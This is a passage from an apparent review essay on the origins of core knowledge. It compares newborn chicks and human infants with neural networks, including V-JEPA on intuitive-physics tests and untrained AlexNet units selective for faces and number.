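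The effect size d is similar to Hedges' g. Here it measures the difference from chance, and all four values are very large. The preference faded in the second minute, which suggests that the chicks' memory for the hidden object was limited.

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. They call it an inductive bias because it leads chicks beyond what they have seen and limits what they can learn. Each chick completed more than 1,300 test trials on average, which makes the results very secure for these individual birds but much less so for chicks in general. With four chicks in each world, a comparison of the two groups would miss a difference of one standard deviation nearly four times in five. The experiment therefore shows that contrary experience did not reverse the expectation, though it might have weakened it.

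Another explanation is that the chicks went to where they had last seen the object. This would lead them to the right choice whenever the object moved behind a screen, including in the world where it changed places. It doesn't explain correct choices in the trials where a screen covered the object, because the chick last saw it in the middle. But only one screen moved in those trials, so a chick that followed the moving screen would also choose correctly. Researchers could help separate these explanations by having one screen carry the object away while the other moves similarly without it.

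The chicks may also have learned what usually happened in the videos without acting on it. The videos played regardless of what the chick did, so a correct prediction brought little reward. To show that the chicks could not learn the unnatural rule, the experimenters would need to give them a stronger incentive to use it.

The chicks in the first experiment did have some experience of an object going out of sight, since a chick that turned away from the monitor and looked back would usually find the object still there. Wood and colleagues stress that experience matters. In earlier work from the same laboratory, chicks that watched objects make visible jumps later did worse on tests of object permanence. Visible violations of continuity therefore seem to weaken the expectation, while hidden ones do not. These results fit an inborn tendency that needs ordinary visual experience to develop or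 persist better than they fit fixed knowledge that experience cannot change.

### From chicks to babies

Vallortigara argues in *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it* (2024) that comparing species that are mature at birth with those that are not can reveal innate mechanisms. The case for applying the chick results to people is strongest where chicks and people show the same limits and rely on corresponding parts of the brain. Chicks represent objects mainly through the optic tectum. Its human counterpart, the superior colliculus, may explain how newborns perceive a rod in stroboscopic motion. But in 2024 Spelke knew of no study that had imaged subcortical activity in chicks or human infants during a test of core knowledge, so the shared mechanism is still inferred from behaviour and anatomy.

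Chicks and human infants may also differ in how they come to have these expectations. A chick has to keep up with its mother soon after hatching, whereas adults carry a human baby for months. Natural selection could therefore have favoured an innate expectation in chicks and left more to learning in people. Chicks take the height of a screen into account within days, while infants seem to need about 3½ months. Chicks show that a brain can develop expectations about hidden objects after very little experience of seeing objects hidden. This weakens any claim that such experience is always necessary, but it cannot establish how human infants acquire the same expectations.

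Some developmental scientists reject the division between innate and learned knowledge. Moore (2009) discusses an article by John Spencer and colleagues that criticises "core knowledge" and similar terms as unhelpful. On this view, every ability results from continuous interaction between genes, cells and surroundings, and calling one innate does not explain how it developed. Moore and David Lewkowicz argued in 2024 that researchers should treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments rule it out. Spelke considers this an impossible standard, since no experiment can remove every source of stimulation from a living animal. She is right that a useful experiment tests particular alternatives, but a chick's early success still does not show what produced it.

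Experience can also change an expectation, but that doesn't show that the expectation was learned. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* cites a study of 4½-month-olds who saw an object stay up without visible support. Once they had seen that a hidden hand was holding it, they no longer treated the event as unusual. The infants may have revised their beliefs about support, or kept those beliefs and counted the hand as a support.

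Wood and colleagues propose one way that object permanence could develop before an animal sees anything. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. A learning rule in the developing brain strengthens the connection between two cells according to when each is active. In simulations, self-organising networks that combined such waves with this rule became better prepared for visual tasks. If the same process produces object permanence, nativists and empiricists are each partly right. The expectation would be innate by Spelke's definition, because it exists before any encounter with an object, but it would also depend on connections changing in response to patterned activity. The proposal remains speculative, because nobody has shown that altering the waves alters what a chick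 expects of a hidden object.

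## Networks trained on video and on a child's or chick's view

After very little visual experience, newly hatched chicks expect a hidden object to persist. Researchers cannot remove what developed in a chick's brain before hatching, but they can train a network from random weights on video and test whether the same expectation appears. Most of these tests follow the method used with infants and compare the network's responses to matched possible and impossible events.

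### PLATO and its ready-made objects

An early success was PLATO, a network that Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind described in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. PLATO received each video with masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object and linked each object from one frame to the next. One part of the network compressed each object into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict those numbers in the next frame.

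The test of PLATO measured prediction error in place of an infant's looking time. After training on the equivalent of as little as 28 hours of video, PLATO made larger errors on events that broke principles such as continuity and solidity than on matched possible events. Versions that compressed the whole frame into one code, without separate objects, did worse. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote an editorial about the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

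PLATO learned its physical principles, which counts against the claim that each one must be innate. But its designers had already divided the scene into lasting objects, which is much of what Spelke's core system for objects is supposed to do. A nativist could cite the result as support, because PLATO learned best when the objects were supplied in advance.

### How V-JEPA learns

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, acquires expectations about objects. The network receives no object masks and has no separate codes for objects.

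During training, a program hides large blocks of each clip. An encoder turns the visible part into features, which are lists of numbers, and a predictor uses them to predict the features of the hidden part. A second encoder, the target encoder, computes the correct features from the complete clip. Training reduces the error

‖p(f(V)) − f̄(H)‖₁,

where V is the visible part, H is the hidden part, f is the encoder, p is the predictor and f̄ is the target encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If the predicted features were (0.2, 0.9) and the correct ones (0.5, 0.7), the error would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

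The error would also be zero if both encoders gave every video the same features, which would be useless. To discourage this, gradient descent changes only f and p, while the target encoder slowly follows f:

θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ.

Here θ are the weights of f, θ̄ are those of f̄, and α is a number just below 1. With α = 0.998, the weights of the target encoder move 0.2% of the way towards those of f at each step. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network discard unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

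Garrido and colleagues left V-JEPA's trained weights unchanged for the tests. The network received the first frames of a short clip and predicted the features of the next frames. The researchers call the difference between predicted and actual features "surprise". They averaged it over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average, so guessing would give 50%.

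### Scores on the first tests

V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two language models that can process video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked the language models to identify the impossible video. All three models did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 were trained on different videos, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of predicting features rather than pixels.

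These are best-case scores, because the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave the highest accuracy for each network and principle. But they did this for every method, so this choice cannot easily explain V-JEPA's lead.

Performance varied widely between principles. Five smaller V-JEPA networks averaged 86% for object permanence in IntPhys, 86% for continuity and 84% for constancy of shape, while untrained networks scored about 51%. In GRASP, they also beat untrained networks on support, gravity and inertia, but not reliably on solidity, collision or constancy of colour. In InfLevel, they succeeded on permanence but failed on gravity and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low, that the training videos rarely showed interactions between objects, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

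The smallest training set contained 128 hours of unique video from a large collection of online tutorials, which is as much as a baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees in two weeks. A network trained on it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle. However, the researchers kept total training equal to 30 years of video, so the network went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times. The type of video also mattered, as networks trained on short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

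Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge. Their result weakens the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for permanence and continuity, since a network with no built-in representation of objects became sensitive to violations of both. It doesn't weaken the argument for solidity, which the rotating-screen experiment was meant to test in infants. The network also had innate structure in Elman's broader sense, because its designers chose its architecture and the task of predicting features.

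### Harder tests

IntPhys soon became so easy that it no longer separated the best networks. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a ball rolls along a path with or without a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if there is no brick, so its motion alone does not show whether the video is physically possible.

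| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | codes from an autoencoder | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| V-JEPA | its own features | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | its own features | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

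The main-set scores are again the best of several runs. V-JEPA's fall to near chance might mean that its earlier success depended on simple scenes. Limited memory might also explain the fall, because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

Scores on the older tests also vary between studies. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% on GRASP for the original V-JEPA, while Garrido and colleagues reported 66%. Further training raised the score from 50.7% to 55.6% with video alone, and to 57.8% with video and physical time series.

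Networks that generate video do poorly on a different kind of test. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical frames with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and the same box just past that point. A pair counted as correct only if both generated videos showed the right outcome. The best network succeeded on 18.3% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below 25% because a network that generates the same outcome for both frames gets the pair wrong.

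When Luo and colleagues stated the outcome in the prompt, the best score rose to 73.7%. The networks could often draw the right ending but did not infer it from the first frame. The frame contained the necessary information, since a language model that processes images changed its answer on 61% of steps that crossed a tipping point and on only 15% of equally large steps that did not. The test requires precise physical judgement, so a network could fail it and still have object permanence.

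### Errors that have little to do with physics

A high prediction error does not always mean that a network has detected something impossible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

| Below the ball | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
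|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

On average, the error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The error was therefore consistent with an understanding of support when the ball was over the opening, but not with an understanding of solidity when it was over the platform. In a separate experiment on a smaller V-JEPA 2 network, repeating a single frame raised the error even though nothing impossible happens in a still picture. A linear classifier using V-JEPA 2's features distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with only 58% accuracy. The features thus contain a little information about physical possibility that the error does not reliably reflect.

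Results from other networks are ambiguous in the same way. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small network's error rose when objects jumped to random places, as expected if the network had learned continuity. But Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours also raised this network's error. The ball experiment does not overturn the results on permanence, because it covers only one kind of event and V-JEPA was already weak on solidity.

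Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the error rises at the place and time of the violation. They marked the parts of each frame where the possible and impossible videos differed and recalculated the scores from those parts alone. On PLATO's test videos, a V-JEPA network trained on recordings from children's head cameras scored about 80% for continuity over the whole frame but only 54% in the marked parts, so much of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the picture. The large V-JEPA network scored about 68% over the whole frame and 73% in the marked parts, so its response to broken continuity was at least partly in the right place.

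The local score can also be unreliable when an object vanishes, because the empty background left in the impossible video may be easier to predict than the moving object in the possible one. Xu and Cai suggest this may explain why some prediction errors were lower for the impossible video, but they have not tested it.

### Video from a child's head

Adults film and edit most online video for other adults. To train networks on something closer to a child's experience, researchers use video from head cameras worn by children. SAYCam has 472 hours from three children between 6 and 32 months old, and the newer BabyView has 868 hours from 34 children.

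*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trained networks on SAYCam without labels, then used labelled examples to fit a simple readout that sorted pictures into categories. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child. The best of these networks averaged 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also learned to pick out objects reasonably well, which suggests that children may not need an innate ability to do this.

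Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's view and the words spoken to the child. The network matched a word to the right picture out of four 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This weakens the case that children need innate constraints to learn a first set of word meanings. But naming and sorting pictures don't test whether a network can predict what happens to a ball behind a screen.

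In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, where it scored 50%, exactly chance. But V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored only 52%, so the test was too hard to show whether a child's view is worse training material. Xu and Cai used easier tests. Their BabyView network improved from about 50% to the mid-50s on IntPhys and stayed near 50% on PLATO's test videos.

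These networks had relatively little training. Including repetitions, the SAYCam network processed about 260 hours of video and the BabyView network about 1,500, while Garrido and colleagues' network processed 30 years' worth from a 128-hour dataset. The low scores might therefore come from short training and smaller networks rather than the child's view.

A different objective worked much better on the same kind of recordings. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to predict a video frame from 10% of its patches and an earlier frame. The earlier frame shows what things look like, so the patches from the later frame mainly convey how those things moved. To find an object, the researchers alter the input so that one small patch appears to move, and whatever moves with it in the predicted frame counts as part of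 the same object.

After training on BabyView, the network judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy and separated objects about as well as some networks trained on human-labelled outlines. On a short physical test with a hand and one or two objects, it scored close to 100% in almost every category, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same recordings did not. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. Hiding equal shares of both frames during training made the network substantially worse, so the original objective supplied a useful inductive bias.

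The physical test was fairly lenient. The network received the hand's final position, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. The starting frame and the outcome were less than half a second apart, so the task could not test object permanence.

Aw and colleagues call their view a form of "architectural nativism", in which the architecture, the learning rule and the programs that extract answers are innate, while experience supplies the content. They argue that their results challenge nativists who think much of the content is innate too. But their program for finding objects already treats parts that move together as one object. This rule is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, and shared motion is the cue that four-month-olds use with a half-hidden rod. A nativist could reply that the researchers moved this piece of core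 knowledge from the weights into the program.

Head-camera video also reflects the child's own choices. A child turns towards interesting things, approaches them and picks them up, which might make the recordings easier to learn from. Orhan and Lake point out that a passive network cannot shape its own experience in this way, so it may learn less than a child. The recordings start at about five or six months, after infants have begun to react to impossible disappearances in the laboratory, so they do not show the experience from which those reactions developed.

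### Networks in the chicks' chambers

With chicks, researchers can match a network's visual experience to the animal's much more closely. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts chicks, which can learn recognition from a single object, with networks that typically need thousands or millions of labelled images.

Justin Wood's laboratory then tested whether networks need more data than chicks do. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), the researchers rebuilt a chick's chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what an agent would see as it moved around, and trained networks on those images. The networks solved the same task as the chicks, recognising the object from new views. In 2023, Lalit Pandey and colleagues in the laboratory reported the same result for vision transformers, which have fewer built-in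 assumptions about images than earlier designs.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) made the comparison stricter by letting artificial agents move around the virtual chamber on their own. Curiosity rewards replaced a chick's attachment to its imprinted object. The agents came to prefer the familiar object but, unlike almost all the chicks, mostly recognised it only from views similar to ones they had already seen. Images from the chamber can be enough for a network to learn a representation that works across views, but these agents did not learn to act on one.

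The chick-chamber networks weaken the claim that a single object provides too little data for a general-purpose learner, but they do not explain object permanence, because they were tested on recognition. Wood and colleagues raised chicks that never saw an object hidden, and these chicks still went to the correct screen when an object disappeared. V-JEPA's training videos are full of objects that pass behind other things, so its success does not show that a network can learn object permanence without seeing such events. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to train a network only on the chicks' world without hiding and then test it on hidden objects.

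### Looking for an object code

Showing that a network uses a symbol-like object code requires a causal intervention. A network could pass a test of surprise by learning that a patch of colour that disappears at one edge of a screen usually reappears at the other, without any code that stands for the same object before, while and after it is hidden.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Kording and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on still images carry a signal for whether two patches of a picture belong to the same object. The signal guides attention, and removing it makes the networks worse at their tasks. It is strong in several kinds of vision transformer but much weaker in one trained to fill in missing pixels, so the training objective matters as well as the architecture.

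But this signal does not identify whole, individual objects very well. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that it weakens as the distance between two patches grows, so it links the parts of large objects poorly. It also groups separate objects more readily when they belong to the same class. By contrast, the ten-month-olds who saw a duck and a shoe seemed to ignore the objects' kinds. The networks processed still images, so the signal also can't show whether these networks would represent an object as the same one after it had been hidden.

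In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) claims to have found and changed VideoMAE's representation of whether events are physically possible. Alam trained a classifier to separate possible from impossible events using the network's activity, then added the direction the classifier had learned to that activity. This changed the classifier's output, as adding a classifier's own direction normally does. Alam did not measure whether VideoMAE's predictions about the video changed. The classifier was about as accurate in the first layer (69.8%) as in its best layer (70.1%), so it may have relied on simple visual cues.

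A more convincing experiment would change V-JEPA's internal representation, as researchers did when they moved an adjective to a different role inside a language model. Suppose a ball rolls behind the left of two screens. If V-JEPA has a code for the ball with a separate part for its location, researchers should be able to change that part from "left" to "right". The prediction error should then be low if the ball comes out from behind the right screen and high if it comes out from behind the left one. None of the V-JEPA studies described here did this. PLATO would be easier to test this way because its designers gave each object its own code.

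## Faces and number before any training

In the tests of object permanence described in the last section, video networks with random weights did no better than guessing. Untrained networks do much better with faces and with numbers of dots. Researchers have found units in them that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and units that respond most to a particular number of dots. Since nobody designed these units or trained them on data, their selectivity comes from random wiring within a particular architecture, a source that the choice between evolved knowledge and learning leaves out. Newborns also respond to faces and number, so some of what they bring to learning might have a similar origin.

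### Newborns and face-like patterns

Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, a textbook figure, shows two patterns made of the same three elements, only one of which resembles a face. Newborns looked at the face-like pattern nearly twice as long as at the other. In one study of this preference, the babies' average age was 53 minutes.

In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed that infant face recognition involves two processes. CONSPEC is inborn information about the structure of faces, and it draws a newborn's gaze to anything with roughly that structure. CONLERN learns what members of the baby's own species look like, but does not influence where babies look until they are two months old. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski trace the theory to Gabriel Horn's research on imprinting in chicks. The theory requires very little innate content, because a rough template is enough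 if it keeps the baby looking at faces to learn from.

Newborns may not need a face template to prefer faces. Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion found in 2004 that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, including ones that do not look like faces. This general preference would favour faces because eyes take up more space than a mouth. In *Origins of neonates’ face preference*, Dong and Zhang still frame the issue as a choice between domain-specific and domain-general accounts.

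### Growing up without seeing faces

Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces have supported different conclusions. Yoichi Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for six months to two years, while their carers wore masks. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred faces to objects and could tell individual faces apart. Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of monkeys raised in a similar way. These monkeys had not developed the normal patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces, and they looked more at hands than at faces.

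Arcaro's scans do not necessarily conflict with Sugita's findings, because a preference for faces could depend on parts of the brain outside those patches. The two studies' looking results do conflict, however. Sugita's results support an inborn preference for faces that survives long deprivation, while Arcaro's suggest that monkeys learn to look at whatever has been important to them, such as the hands that fed them.

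*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) cites studies that found face-selective areas in the visual cortex of adults blind from birth. In a 2020 experiment, for example, such areas responded when blind participants touched 3D-printed faces. These areas can therefore form in people who have never seen a face. But blind adults have touched faces and heard people talk for decades, so the studies do not rule out a role for other kinds of experience.

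*Infant Neuroimaging and the Origins of Face Responses in Human Cortex* (Saxe and Kosakowski, 2025) reviews newer brain imaging studies of awake infants. It covers three regions that respond to faces in adults: one in the visual cortex, one in the temporal lobe that helps with social perception, and one in the frontal lobe. The studies do not support a slow spread of responses from the back of the brain to the front, which would be expected if babies first learned to see faces and only later learned their social meaning. Science Connected Magazine's *Babies’ Brains Are Quick to Recognize Faces*, a popular summary of the review, puts the first responses in several areas as early as two months, though babies have already seen a great many faces by then.

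### Matching sounds to shapes

The best-known evidence of number sense at birth comes from Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*. They tested babies 7 to 100 hours old in a maternity hospital. Each baby listened for two minutes to syllables that always came in groups of the same size, such as "ba ba ba ba". The sounds then continued while the baby saw four pictures of coloured shapes. Two of the pictures had as many shapes as there were syllables in each group, and two had a different number.

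| Numbers compared | Ratio | Babies who looked longer at the matching number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 1:3 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 1:3 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 1:2 | 11 of 16 (not statistically significant) |

Six-month-olds can distinguish numbers in a 1:2 ratio and nine-month-olds in a 2:3 ratio, so the newborns' results fit an approximate number sense that becomes more precise with age. If the newborns matched number, their representation was symbol-like in one respect, because it was the same for syllables as for shapes.

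A group of 12 syllables lasted as long as a group of four, so the babies could not have matched the pictures to total duration. The shapes were equally large and equally dense in both kinds of picture, so pictures with more shapes covered more of the screen. But a baby who liked big displays would have preferred those pictures regardless of the sounds, and half the babies heard the smaller number.

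These controls leave one alternative explanation open. Fitting 12 syllables into the same time makes them shorter and faster, so a baby who associated fast sounds with a large coloured area would also have looked at the "matching" picture. Matching speed to area is less natural than matching number, but newborns do connect different kinds of quantity. Bonn, Netskou and colleagues (2019), in *The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns*, noted that newborns spontaneously associate changes in number, length and duration, and tested whether they also link these to brightness. Some psychologists argue from such findings that infants start with a general sense of "more" and "less". Turati, Gava and colleagues (2013), in *Number versus extent in newborns’ spontaneous preference for collections of dots*, found that newborns respond to number when the researchers control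 for the amount of material, and vice versa. Newborns therefore seem to be somewhat sensitive to number, but they may not keep it separate from other quantities.

The 2009 study was also small. The researchers included 48 babies and excluded 50, mostly for fussiness. They noted that nobody had directly shown older infants matching large numbers across the senses without training. They suggested that newborns succeed because they are less distracted than older infants by the differences between sounds and pictures, which is possible but needs its own test.

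### Looking for face units in a random network

Baek and colleagues used AlexNet, an image-recognition network that begins with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer contains many filters, each a small grid of weights, and applies every filter at every position in the picture. The fifth layer has 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions, which makes 43,264 units. The researchers drew all the weights at random and did not train the network.

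They then gave the network 200 pictures from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the other classes, with a p-value below 0.001 each time. In 100 random networks, an average of 250 units passed, or about 0.6% of the layer. The researchers measured the strength of the preference with an index:

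FSI = (R̄_face − R̄_other) / √((σ²_face + σ²_other) / 2),

where R̄ is a unit's average response and σ the spread of its responses. If a unit averaged 1.2 for faces and 0.8 for everything else, with a spread of 0.5 in both cases, its index would be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Sampling error cannot explain the result, even with 43,264 candidate units. If the class of the picture made no difference, only about 22 units would pass a single comparison at this threshold by favouring faces, and fewer still would pass all five. The selected units also responded more to four sets of faces that were not used to select them.

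The size of the pool also matters because each unit computes a different random function of the picture. With 43,264 units, a few will probably respond to whatever the pictures of one class have in common. In the network that Baek and colleagues analysed most closely, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. Among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection, they found selective units for 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. These tended to be classes whose members look alike and have a simple shape. Faces are also such a class, and the network does not favour them over the others.

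Simple image properties could still explain the face units' responses. Baek and colleagues ruled out the crudest cues by matching the image classes for brightness, contrast, size and position. They also tested scrambled faces and versions that kept the texture but not the overall layout. The face units responded no more to these pictures than to ordinary objects, so their response to faces depends on the arrangement as well as the parts. They also responded less to upside-down faces. A reconstruction of the picture that best activates each unit resembled a blurred average face. A unit with such a template detects a layout of light and dark areas. This is a low-level property in one sense, but newborns' preference for faces may also require nothing more.

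*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier conference abstract from the same group (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), created its untrained network by randomly permuting AlexNet's weights. If those weights came from a trained network, shuffling them would have preserved their overall distribution, which training had shaped. The 2021 study avoided this problem by drawing new random weights. It found similar numbers of face units when the researchers varied the spread of those weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value.

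### Units tuned to a number of dots

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) found number-selective units in a network trained only to recognise objects. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, where Baek also worked, later found such units in an untrained network.

The test uses pictures of 1 to 30 dots in three styles. In the first, the dots vary in size and spacing. In the second, their total area and density stay the same regardless of number. The third uses various shapes, spread over an outline of constant area. A unit passes if a statistical test detects an effect of number on its response (p < 0.01) but no effect of style, alone or in combination with number. Of the 37,632 units in the trained network's last convolutional layer, 9.6% passed.

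According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the tuned units in Kim's network combine signals from earlier units whose activity rises or falls with the number of dots. Suppose one early unit's activity is 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for one to five dots, and another's is 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0. A later unit that adds them receives 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, so it responds most to three dots, and random weights will produce many such sums.

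Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the 2019 study had tested tens of thousands of units with only 336 pictures, seven for each combination of number and style. With that many pictures, they found that 12.8% of units passed the test even in an untrained network, which they considered absurd. When they repeated the test on the trained network with 20 pictures per combination, only about 2% passed, and with 80 none did. They concluded that the number units resulted from too little data.

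Their results support a different conclusion. If the units had passed only by luck, about 1% would have kept passing however many pictures the researchers used, because the test for number has a 1% error rate. But to pass, a unit must also show no detectable effect of style, and more pictures make even a tiny effect detectable. The fall to zero therefore suggests that every unit, though it responds to number, is also at least slightly sensitive to the size, density or shape of the dots.

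### How random is a random network?

Convolution gives an untrained network a good deal of structure. A filter that responds to one dot will respond to the same dot anywhere in the picture, so a later unit that adds up the filter's responses over a wide area receives more input when there are more dots. Baek and colleagues attribute the face units' tolerance for changes in position and size mainly to convolution, pooling (which summarises neighbouring responses) and the stacking of layers. Face-selective units were also more common in deeper layers, making up 0.008% of units in the first layer, 0.49% in the third and 0.58% in the fifth. Brains do not copy one set of weights across the visual field, so Baek and colleagues call convolution biologically implausible, though they think the repeating layout of the visual cortex could have a similar effect.

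*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that networks with only simple filters for fine visual detail discriminate numbers remarkably well before any training. These filters are part of the architecture and contain no knowledge of number, so the paper attributes number sense to simple innate constraints combined with general-purpose learning.

Random networks resemble brains less than some reports suggested. Baek and colleagues found no significant difference between the typical selectivity of their face units and that of monkey neurons, but a second test showed the two distributions differed. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also found number units before training, but these units mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, whereas real neurons cover the middle range more evenly. The trained network's units were more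 like real neurons, and their responses varied less.

A more general claim is that random networks predict activity in the visual cortex as well as trained ones do. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) re-examines one such finding for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The untrained network's apparent lead depended on how the analysis normalised the responses. In brain scans from eight other people, processed in the standard way for that dataset, the untrained network was never ahead.

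### What training adds

To study the effect of experience on face units, Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet to classify three sets of pictures. They compared the results with untrained networks:

| Training pictures | Face-selective units counted | Average selectivity compared with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4,267 | – |
| 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces | 2,452 | lower |
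| all of ImageNet | 3,561 | lower |
| all of ImageNet, with faces as an extra class | 3,585 | higher |

Training on labelled faces reduced the number of face units but made the remaining ones more selective, and a classifier using their responses detected faces more accurately. The extra faces came from the study's own pictures, so some of this gain may reflect familiarity with them. Training without faces made both selectivity and detection worse.

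Baek and colleagues compare this loss to the missing face patches in Arcaro's monkeys. On their account, primates start with rough face selectivity, which is refined by seeing faces and weakens without that experience. But selectivity also fell in the networks trained on all of ImageNet, which contains many faces but no face label. Seeing faces was therefore not enough to preserve selectivity in these networks, and learning to classify other things weakened it. Monkeys that grow up normally develop face patches without face labels.

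For number, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared a random AlexNet with one trained on ImageNet:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Units selective for number | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Average selectivity index of these units | 0.569 | 0.948 |
| Choosing the picture with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Choosing the higher proportion of white dots, when the count of white dots favours the other picture | 49.9% | 60.6% |

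Training made little difference to the network's performance on the first three measures. The last measure is harder. For example, one picture might have six white dots out of 12 and another four out of six. The second has a higher proportion of white dots but fewer of them, so a learner that confuses count with proportion will choose wrongly. Young children perform near chance on such problems and improve with age. The untrained network was also at chance, while the trained one had begun to separate the two quantities.

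Cho and colleagues explained the improvement geometrically. They identified the directions in a network's activity along which responses vary with number, and those along which they vary with proportion. The angle between the two sets is

θ = cos⁻¹ σ_max(V_Nᵀ V_P),

where V_N and V_P contain the directions for number and proportion, and σ_max is the largest cosine that directions from the two sets can form. If number varies along (1, 0) and proportion along (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the angle about 53 degrees. A decoder that measures activity along (1, 0) to read number will then also be affected by proportion, since each step along (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.6 to its reading. At 90 degrees, it would add nothing.

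Training on natural images widened the angle between the directions for number and proportion in all 12 network designs that Cho and colleagues tested. It also reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of the two quantities. Learning without labels and training on structured artificial images had similar effects. To test whether the angle matters, the researchers widened it directly by altering the activity of trained networks. They then removed the directions for one quantity and measured how much this harmed a decoder for the other. Widening the angle reduced the harm. It hardly changed how accurately the decoders could read either quantity from the intact activity, so equally readable codes can differ in how well they keep two quantities apart.

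This is the most informative recent evidence about the untrained networks because it shows that they have real sensitivity to number and identifies what they lack. However, AlexNet does not need to judge number or proportion to classify photographs, so the network itself may use neither quantity.

### From a selective unit to a symbol

A selective unit shows that information about a category or quantity is available in the network's activity. The face units weaken the common inference that if a newborn has a selective neuron, natural selection must have specified what it responds to, because random wiring can also make a unit selective. Baek and colleagues add that genes might still control how the random connections grow, and might explain why face-selective neurons appear in the same place in different animals. Random wiring also does not explain why babies look at faces. A random network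 has units for horns as well as faces, and nothing in it gives the face units more influence over behaviour, whereas in a newborn something must connect the response to eye movements.

An untrained network's selective units are not yet representations in the sense used here, because the network produces no behaviour that depends on them. Baek and colleagues detected faces with a separate classifier trained on labelled faces. It worked about as well with the 465 face units as with all 43,264 units in the layer. It also worked about as well with units that preferred other classes, so it did not need face units to detect a face.

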